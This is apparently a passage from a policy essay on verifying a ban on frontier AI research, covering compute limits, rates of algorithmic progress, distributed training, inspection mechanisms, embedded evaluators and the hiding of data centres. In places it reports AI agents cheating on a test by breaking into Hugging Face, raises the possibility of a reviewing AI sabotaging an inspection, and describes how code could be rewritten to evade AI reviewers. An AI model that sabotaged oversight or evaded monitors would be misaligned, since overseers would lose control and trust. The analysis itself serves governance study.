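Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first attempt to measure this. He started with two openly available 2024 models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because their developers had described the training in detail. He also examined the three earlier models that led to these two. He listed 36 innovations that the five models used in pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and left out famous ideas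 that neither company had adopted.

For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the FLOP for every model its authors had trained, including those trained only for comparison. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of their chips. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. They trained all their models for that paper on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. A single H100 could repeat that in about 11 hours at full speed.

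Half of the innovations on the list took no more than 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in about 35 hours. Barnett also found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the list. He concluded that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The thresholds in the MIRI draft are much higher than 10²¹. The table compares them with Barnett's list. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the last column assumes that the real work took ten times as much computing as reported.

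| Total computing allowed | Innovations that fit, as published | Innovations that fit, at ten times the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| 10²² FLOP (the draft requires no approval below this) | 24 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's ceiling) | 36 of 36 | 29 of 36 |

The draft would allow even more than this, because it limits each training run separately, while Barnett's totals cover all the runs in a paper. The innovation on the list that used the most compute, a way to train a model to predict several words at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about nine months to do that much computation.

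The eight-chip result is less certain because Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those 23, 14 needed eight H100s or fewer. Figures are missing for ten of the twelve innovations that took more than 10²² FLOP, and those ten probably ran on large clusters. If all 13 innovations without figures needed more than eight H100s, the share needing eight or fewer would be 39 per cent.

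Limits on FLOP and limits on chips also block different innovations. Nine innovations took almost no computing, and most of those are ways to split a known calculation across many chips. Testing these didn't require training a whole model, but it did require a big cluster for a short time, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A law that limited researchers to both 10²¹ FLOP and eight H100s would have allowed at most 12 of the 36 innovations, including the Transformer.

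Recent innovations took more computing to develop. Excluding the nine that needed almost no computing, the FLOP used to develop a new method grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the trend continued, the median innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and limits near that level might start to slow research. But the trend partly reflects how much computing laboratories could afford. Barnett expects researchers with less computing to run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

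Barnett works at MIRI, which argues for restricting research, and his result supports that case. But he published the whole list, so anyone can check his calculations. It matters more that he could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he left out everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A method that takes little computing power to invent can still be of little use without a large cluster. Most studies of algorithmic efficiency assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing power in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested that assumption.

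The researchers began with a small modern Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computing, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. The researchers then trained Transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one piece after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extended to the larger training runs of 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 352 times from early Transformers.

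The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing computing power differently between model size and training data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which corrected an earlier rule for this division. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had made training another 3.7 times more efficient by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have increased efficiency only about 20 times, less than chips improved over the same period.

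Gundlach and colleagues infer that a legal limit on computing could slow algorithmic progress, because developers would miss the gains that come only with scale and might not recognise a valuable method that looked unimpressive in a small test. Scher cites a 2025 interview with Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer as evidence of a related problem, that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly.

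The two main examples differ on how much this would help a ban. The Chinchilla work took about 10²³ FLOP and would have been hard to do on a few chips. The earlier rule it corrected was wrong partly because it was based on small models. But the Transformer took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, and by Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2017. Its inventors could see that it worked long before anyone had a cluster large enough to get the full benefit.

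A company training just below the MIRI ceiling would also get most of the benefit, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 75 times larger than the 2023 runs for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 352-fold gain. So the effect of scale mainly limits people with a handful of chips. This effect is uncertain, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend by a factor of around a million.

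### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.83 a year. Barnett rounds the yearly factor to 3, while Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Parker Whitfill's argument that the 22,000 figure may be about ten times too high, because better methods and bigger training runs arrived together and their effects are hard to separate.

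All of these figures stop in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate that this change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computing would have, though such models cost much more to run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares two models from the second half of 2024. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, against 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better and was trained on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which also leave out the experiments before the final run. A comparison of two models can't establish a yearly rate.

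If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed limit buys 100 times as much effective computing after

ln 100 / ln g

years. At 3 times a year that is about 4.2 years. At 6 times a year, which would require progress about 1.6 times as fast, it is about 2.6. A lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match what 10²⁶ could do when the law passed. By Barnett's estimate, that is about the top of the range that frontier developers used in 2025.

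Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but to cancel a hundredfold gain they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. Because 16 H100s can do that much computation in about a week, enforcing the law would then depend on finding every group of 16 chips.

A research ban would slow the erosion by reducing the number of people looking for better methods. The next table shows the effect if a ban cuts effort to 10 per cent, the top of Scher's informal range. The erosion would take ten times as long if progress is proportional to effort, and a little over three times as long if progress grows with the square root of effort.

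| Growth in efficiency per year | Years to a 100-fold gain, full effort | 10% effort, proportional | 10% effort, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 6.2 | 62 | 20 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 42 | 13 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 26 | 8 |

The proportional and square-root assumptions are both weak. Progress would be proportional only if researchers never duplicated one another's work and those who defied a ban were as productive as the average researcher was before it. They might be the most determined people in the field, but they would have lost their colleagues and most of their chips. The square root is only a convenient way to represent duplication, and nobody has measured whether it fits AI research under a ban.

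The calculation also assumes that a past rate of progress would continue under very different conditions. Research budgets and training runs grew throughout 2012–2023, and both would stop growing under a ban. If much of the measured progress came from larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, progress would slow even if researchers kept working at full effort. At the pace they report for tiny runs, a hundredfold gain would take about 15 years. But companies already have unpublished methods, and a leak after the ban took effect could deliver several years of progress at once.

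The estimates of 42 years and 13 years are therefore poor forecasts. They are more useful for comparing policies, because under either assumption a ban that actually removed 90 per cent of the effort would make a training limit last several times longer.

### When AI systems do the research

The table treats effort as something people supply, which is becoming less true. Improving a training method involves thinking of a change, writing the code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. AI systems already do much of the coding at frontier laboratories. If they could do the rest, a covert project would no longer have to recruit scarce experts.

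METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best outside evidence of how much AI is speeding up the company's own development. METR estimated a twofold acceleration, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the increase was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though this share is also very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Staff told METR that AI still worked mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

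Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the deletions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a fair point, and it implies that a few pages of text could speed up a competitor, which a limit on chips can't prevent.

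METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index could also understate future improvement if automation spreads to more of the research.

The more dramatic numbers deserve less weight. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR called their answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic has said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher got done.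 His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. In September, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, a figure based on ratings by its own models.

None of this shows that a small covert project could match Anthropic's speed-up, because Anthropic has a huge amount of computing power for experiments. METR found that the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training, but it didn't find that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration with 16 chips.

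Automated research is a problem for a ban because an AI researcher can be copied as quickly as a file, while a human researcher takes years to train. Running at a tenth of full speed, 16 H100s could generate about 8,000 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion weights. That is enough for 160 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second continuously. It is unknown whether 160 copies of an openly available model would discover anything important, and they would have to share the chips with their own experiments.

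Much therefore depends on whether AI research is limited by ideas and labour or by computing for experiments. Scher notes that nobody has settled this publicly. If experiments are the bottleneck, the extra copies will mostly wait for chips, and a limit on computing will slow AI researchers as much as human ones. If labour is the bottleneck, the copies can replace the people the ban drove away. Suppose a ban left 10 per cent of the human researchers and AI made each twice as productive. Effort would then be 20 per cent of its old level, and the 42 years in the table would fall to 21. If AI made each ten times as productive, the ban would cause no delay.

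Automation helps enforcement in one respect, because intensive monitoring of AI systems, as Scher points out, raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. An inspector could read everything a model writes, but no democracy would readily accept that level of monitoring in a university department. However, a copy of a model on a hidden machine is harder to find than a person, especially if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

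### Training across many small sites

Better algorithms also weaken a limit by letting chips at separate sites work as one large cluster. Chips in ordinary training usually share a building because they exchange data after every step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests on small models with eight groups of chips, it worked about as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data.

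A year later the American company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. The model was trained on a trillion tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is well inside the range for which the MIRI draft would require approval. Barnett cites both projects as examples of progress that could seriously undermine limits on large training runs.

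The draft allows groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. One group of 16 would need about two years to reach the ceiling, but 25 such groups working together could reach it in about a month. Their 400 chips would have cost around $12.5 million in 2025. If the joint run went over the ceiling, it would still be illegal, but none of the 25 sites would have to register. According to Scher, no known method could reliably find every cluster of eight or more H100s in the world.

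An ordinary internet connection would be good enough to link the sites. With standard training methods, a site with 16 H100s can hold a model of roughly 80 billion weights. If each site processes a million tokens per step, 500 steps take about four hours at full speed, and sending the changes to the weights over a gigabit office line takes a little over 20 minutes. Memory is a more serious obstacle, since every site has to hold the whole model, which rules out the largest models. Real chips also run well below full speed, and coordination gets harder as sites are added. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in one month would take at least 250 sites and 4,000 chips, and somebody would probably notice purchases on that scale.

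A ban on research into decentralised training could slow further improvements, but it couldn't withdraw DiLoCo, which anyone can already read about and use.

### What only a rule on research can reach

Past growth gives a rough idea of how much progress could continue under a limit on computing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models grew 4.1 times a year, while algorithmic efficiency grew 2.1 to 2.83 times. The product of these rates is the growth in effective computing. On a logarithmic scale, larger training runs supplied about 58 to 66 per cent of that growth and better algorithms supplied the other 34 to 42 per cent. A strictly enforced ceiling would therefore have removed more than half of it. If AI assistance has raised efficiency growth to 6 times a year, the share from algorithms would now be about 56 per cent.

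Inspectors could catch some algorithmic research by monitoring chips, because some discoveries need a large cluster. About half of the innovations Barnett studied did not need one, and the share beyond inspectors' reach is probably larger when measured by value. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct to the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The experiments that introduced the Transformer could run overnight on one modern chip, so only a rule against the research itself could have prohibited them.

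## How could inspectors check that known laboratories and researchers obey?

To enforce a rule against research itself, inspectors have to find out what researchers are working on. This is easiest at declared organisations, which have known addresses and can lose their permission to operate if they refuse access. Scher's 2026 study of how to verify a research ban lists 28 mechanisms that could help. He took ideas from existing laws and treaties, related fields and the way AI developers work, and left out those he thought least promising.

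The catalogue's 28 mechanisms fall into four groups. Eight help to find or discourage covert projects, twelve apply to declared organisations, five check what known chips are doing, and three keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 don't verify anything in the usual sense. For example, a president could announce that secret AI research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it, which might prevent a violation but wouldn't reveal one.

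Within each group, Scher ranks the mechanisms by how effective they are likely to be, how much they would intrude on privacy, how hard they would be to introduce and how much research they still need. He gives no scores and reports no trials, so the order is one specialist's informal judgement. He concludes that automated methods would work best at declared organisations, and that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find covert projects.

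Organisations and individuals would have to declare themselves if their lawful work resembled banned work, or if they had the skills and resources to do banned work. OpenAI, for example, would have to stop its frontier research but could continue to serve its existing models. Under Article IX of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each government would also stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, such as a training method that a mathematician finds while working on weather forecasts.

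The table lists the eight mechanisms that bear most directly on research inside a company, with their places in Scher's ranking of twelve.

| Rank | Mechanism | Who has to cooperate | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI review of code, experiment logs and documents | The company, which has to submit everything its researchers write | Automated tools that search code for bugs and security flaws |
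| 2 | Resident auditors | The company and its staff | Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants |
| 3 | Monitoring software on work devices | The company's computer department | Software that employers use to stop data leaks |
| 6 | Signed statements by several employees | Staff from different divisions | Certification of accounts under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act |
| 7 | Registration of research plans | Research teams | Ethics boards and approval of clinical trials |
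| 8 | Review before publication | Authors | Secrecy orders on American patent applications |
| 10 | Records that inspectors can request | The company | Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 11 | Tests of models for unexplained gains | The developer, which has to hand over the model | Outside safety testing of AI models |

Monitoring chip-design software and monitoring chip factories rank fourth and fifth, and would matter only if the law also restricted research on better chips. Inspectors would need help from very few companies, because three firms supply most of the design software and a handful make the most advanced chips. Teaching researchers the rules ranks ninth, and making them work in secured rooms without personal devices ranks last.

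### One hidden experiment

Suppose a company with 600 employees serves an approved model and has promised not to do capability research. Six engineers on the team that makes the model cheaper to run think they have found a way to halve the computing needed for training. They decide to test it secretly on a small model.

The engineers first have to register a plan. They could describe the project as work on inference, and an official might well approve it, because many techniques speed up both inference and training. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. But it also means that if the engineers' code does something their plan doesn't mention, they can hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules.

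AI review of the code has a better chance of exposing training disguised as serving, because only training needs code that changes the model's weights. An AI reviewer could look for that code whatever the engineers had named the file, and then tell inspectors that the code contains a new training algorithm without showing them the algorithm.

The reviewer's task would be harder if the company also adapted its model for individual customers, because training code would then be routine and the reviewer would have to judge whether a given method was new. The engineers could also hide code from the reviewer or write it to mislead. Scher thinks it would be difficult to prove to outsiders that every required review took place. He also warns that the reviewing AI might sabotage the inspection.

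An investigation in summer 2026 provides some evidence about how well AI reviewers work. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that these reviewing agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the reviewing agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Their task was to reconstruct what a large group of other agents had done, which is harder than noticing that a program changes a model's weights. Deciding whether a training method is new is probably between the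 two in difficulty.

Monitoring software on the engineers' work laptops could record which programs they ran and which files they copied. Employers already use such software, though Scher notes that letting outside inspectors oversee it would be new. It would miss whiteboard conversations and anything the engineers did on their own computers. This is a large gap, because a good gaming computer could run a test as small as the ones that introduced the Transformer in only a few days. Secured rooms would close the gap during working hours. Scher also suggests using methods that employers use to catch people who secretly hold a second job, such as checking network activity and door records. But neither measure would stop the engineers from working at home in the evening.

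A resident auditor might notice things that software doesn't, such as a serving team that books far more chips than it needs or meets without keeping notes. An uneasy employee could also approach the auditor in person. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, but those at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio failed to notice that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Workers found the damage in 2002, and the operator later admitted that employees had misled the regulator about the lid's condition.

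AI auditors would have less to look at than nuclear inspectors, because a person doing forbidden research looks like anyone else at a computer. The auditors would need to understand the work, and few people do. A note to the treaty from If Anyone Builds It quotes David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing to develop a frontier model. An auditor needs less skill than that, but governments would still recruit from the same small profession as the companies. Article IX of the treaty would therefore place auditors only in selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

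Signed statements are much cheaper. Every few months, five or more employees from different divisions would declare that nobody was doing or planning restricted research. This is modelled on the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's financial reports and punishes wilfully certifying a false one with up to 20 years in prison. But people can honestly sign a false statement if they don't know the truth. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the act, said his subordinates had hidden an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

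In the example, if inspectors chose five signatories at random from all 600 employees, the chance of including at least one of the six engineers would be only about 5 per cent. If they chose the five from a technical department of 60, it would be about 42 per cent. Any of the six who had to sign could still lie, but prosecutors would then have a false signed statement, which is much easier to explain to a jury than a new training algorithm. Scher thinks signed statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, which seems right if the adversary can choose who signs.

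Records would help mainly after something else had raised suspicion. Inspectors could ask for meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, then compare them with one another and with the products the company had released. A cryptographically signed ledger of the company's code would stop engineers from altering past entries, but they could still leave code out. Scher expects companies to accept record-keeping more readily than they would accept resident auditors, but he considers records weaker evidence.

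Review before publication would not catch these engineers, because they don't plan to publish. It would work better on academics, who usually want credit for their discoveries. In the United States, it would also face constitutional objections to prior restraint.

Finally, inspectors could test the company's models. If a ban keeps both computing power and methods from improving, models should stop getting better, so a sudden gain would suggest that somebody had broken the rules. Inspectors would need a baseline, and companies already have some of the data for one. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve.

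Scher treats an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate further. Researchers can't yet reliably predict how good a model will be from the computing, data and methods used to train it. The engineers' discovery might not raise scores at all, since the company could use it to train an equally capable model at half the cost.

How well these checks work depends on whether the company's managers know about the experiment. If they don't, they have a strong reason to help inspectors, because they could lose the business over something that six employees did. If they ordered it, they could make several mechanisms fail together by keeping code out of the review, choosing loyal signatories and telling staff what to say to the auditor. Inspectors would then have to rely more on evidence the company didn't control, such as a whistleblower's report or data from the chips.

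### Why most alarms would be false

Screening researchers would produce mostly false alarms, just as screening requests to a model would, because violators are rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 30,000 researchers, 30 of whom are breaking the rules, using an automated review that flags 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The review would catch 27 violators and miss three, but it would also flag about 1,500 innocent people, so fewer than one in 50 of those flagged would be guilty.

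A second check can reduce the number of false alarms dramatically. The general rule is

odds of guilt after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before any check, the odds that a given researcher is a violator are 1 to 999. The review's detection rate is 18 times its false-alarm rate, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18, giving 18 to 999. If a second, independent check is equally accurate, a second flag multiplies the odds by 18 again, giving 324 to 999. The next table assumes that inspectors act only against people whom every check has flagged.

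| Number of checks | Violators flagged, out of 30 | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | about 1,500 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 24 | 75 | 24% |
| 3 | 22 | 4 | 85% |

If a human investigation took two weeks, it would take about 65 investigators to handle everyone the first check flagged in a year, but only four or five to handle those still flagged after the second. However, the second check would also clear about three of the 27 violators.

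These benefits depend on the two checks making independent errors. Suppose half of the 1,500 innocent people had been flagged because their lawful work resembles restricted research. A second AI that read the same code would probably flag those 750 again. About 790 innocent people would remain flagged after the second check instead of 75, and only 3 per cent of those still flagged would be guilty. The second check should therefore use different evidence. For example, an auditor could interview the researcher, or inspectors could compare the code with the registered plan.

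Repeating the same check can flag more innocent researchers. If the review had a 5 per cent error rate, ran every month and made its mistakes at random, it would flag about 46 per cent of innocent researchers at least once a year. Inspectors could avoid many false alarms by monitoring fewer people. Checking only the 150 people in Luan's estimate would produce seven or eight false alarms each time. But that estimate covers people who could lead a frontier project, and many others could discover a useful training method.

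Nobody knows the reviewer's real error rates. Inspectors could estimate its detection rate by asking trusted engineers to plant forbidden code and counting how often the reviewer found it. But determined violators with a copy of the reviewer could rewrite their code until it passed, so they would escape detection more often than this test suggested.

### What outsiders can see today

Several AI companies have begun to let outsiders in, though not to check compliance with a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

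Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. This arrangement conflicts with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and other specialists, which asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic was working with evaluators who had access inside the company.

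OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests of its models. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

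Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the assessors have much less access than an employee would. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions before publication. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

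OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the programme worthwhile, especially since OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment and detailed reports at least every three months, well beyond a six-week pilot.

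The other arrangements do not verify a research ban either. AI companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The auditor would assess their safety practices. Illinois has an audit law, but the law does not ban capability research, so auditors have no such ban to check. The embedded evaluators examine whether a model behaves badly and whether the company would notice, while the staff around them openly continue to make models more capable.

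Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research on future ones, InfoCom reports. Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. An inspector could check such a rule fairly easily from records of which model did which job, because the rule names one model and one date. Recognising a new training method takes far more judgement. But a waiting period only delays the research.

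Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific claims that a developer makes about safety. Inspectors enforcing a research ban could also use this method. A company could claim, for example, that it had trained no new models since a certain date and had not changed any of its training code, and the inspectors would then know what evidence to ask for.

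Inspectors would need legal power to get that evidence, because OpenAI currently withholds some of the most important parts. The six engineers might well discuss their experiment on Slack, and the colleague most likely to know about it might not be on a list of approved contacts.

### Repression, leaks and lawful science

A government that could read every AI researcher's notes might use them for other purposes. Scher acknowledges that officials could abuse some of his mechanisms to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by implementing them badly. Article IX would go beyond monitoring people at work by letting inspectors track the jobs and whereabouts of people who now work in areas adjacent to restricted topics or who once worked on those topics, even if they left AI years ago.

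Companies worry more about their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take confidential information to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Under an international agreement, some inspectors might come from a rival country and might spy for it. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections to spy on the Iraqi government. A research ban adds another risk, because inspectors who read a laboratory's best training code would learn what the ban is meant to keep from spreading.

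Monitoring could also discourage lawful research. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013, visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by about 20 to 30 per cent, according to a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. Reading those articles was legal. AI researchers might similarly avoid anything close to the limit, including safety research that involves training small models.

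Supporters of monitoring can reply that no human needs to read most of the material. An AI reviewer could work inside the company's building and send out only its findings about compliance, and inspectors would look at the underlying files only if it raised an alarm. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could agree on a single AI system that both trusted to answer a complex question without revealing anything else, though they add that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

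This protects well against leaks, because a connection that carries only a short verdict can't carry much of a company's code. It protects privacy less well. In the example above, more than 98 per cent of the people flagged by the first check were innocent, so inspectors would read the files of about 1,500 people who had done nothing wrong. If inspectors waited for two more independent checks, only about four innocent people would still be flagged. The promise to report only violations is therefore only as reliable as the reviewer and the later checks.

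Automation might also make repression easier. An official who wanted to find critics of the government could change the reviewer's instructions and search everyone's messages in an afternoon. The law could require officials to publish the instructions, and the reviewer's computer could attest to which version it had run. These safeguards would work only if researchers or an independent court could object to a new version before it took effect.

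Legislators could also limit the strictest checks to employees of declared companies, who would accept them as a condition of the job, as people with security clearances do. Academics and hobbyists would keep more of their privacy, but inspectors would probably never check a researcher who tested a training method on a single borrowed H100.

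## Could a secret project be found, and what could be done about it?

Auditors, code reviews and signed statements work only at organisations that inspectors already know about, so inspectors would first have to find a covert project. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban. Their operators could use the chips both to test new training methods and to run AI models that devise the methods and write the code.

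### What gives a data centre away

The heat from a large computing site is hard to hide. One H100 draws 700 watts, and a site with 10,000 of them needs roughly 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or very large chillers, which would be visible from above. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small would look odd.

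Smaller sites look ordinary, because a thousand chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with normal air conditioning. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that. The estimate that satellites can find sites with 10,000 chips or more rests on this one small study, as *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

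A constant load of 10 megawatts also shows up in an electricity company's records, but the government under suspicion may control that company. Cryptocurrency mines, chemical plants and smelters have similar loads, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters to make sure nobody has secretly filled them with chips. Scher and Thiergart write that many existing data centres have enough power for a cluster of several thousand AI chips.

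The operators might not need a secret building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that they could put undeclared chips in a hidden room of a declared data centre, where the heat and power use would not seem unusual. To find the chips, inspectors would have to compare the building with its plans and count the chips in each server room.

Purchases are probably the best clue to a secret project. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the special memory AI chips need. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes got most of their chips through sellers who kept records. Baker and colleagues would also ask suppliers of other specialised equipment who their customers were. Builders and cooling engineers might remember an unusual job.

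Researchers can also reveal a secret project by dropping out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier work, so an intelligence agency could keep track of many of them. Such silence would be weaker evidence just after a ban, when thousands of people would be changing jobs and stopping publication for lawful reasons.

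### How large could a hidden project be?

The table lists the published judgements and the time each cluster would need, at full speed, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest training runs of 2025. The last column gives the deadlines Scher and colleagues propose for authorities to register clusters of that size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Could outsiders find it? | Deadline |
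|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very probably | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably, unless the owner hides it well | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Only with a lot of luck | Year 2 |

A government that tried could hide its chips better than the table suggests. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably conceal clusters of 5,000 chips each, if it had the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though it considers the upper end difficult.

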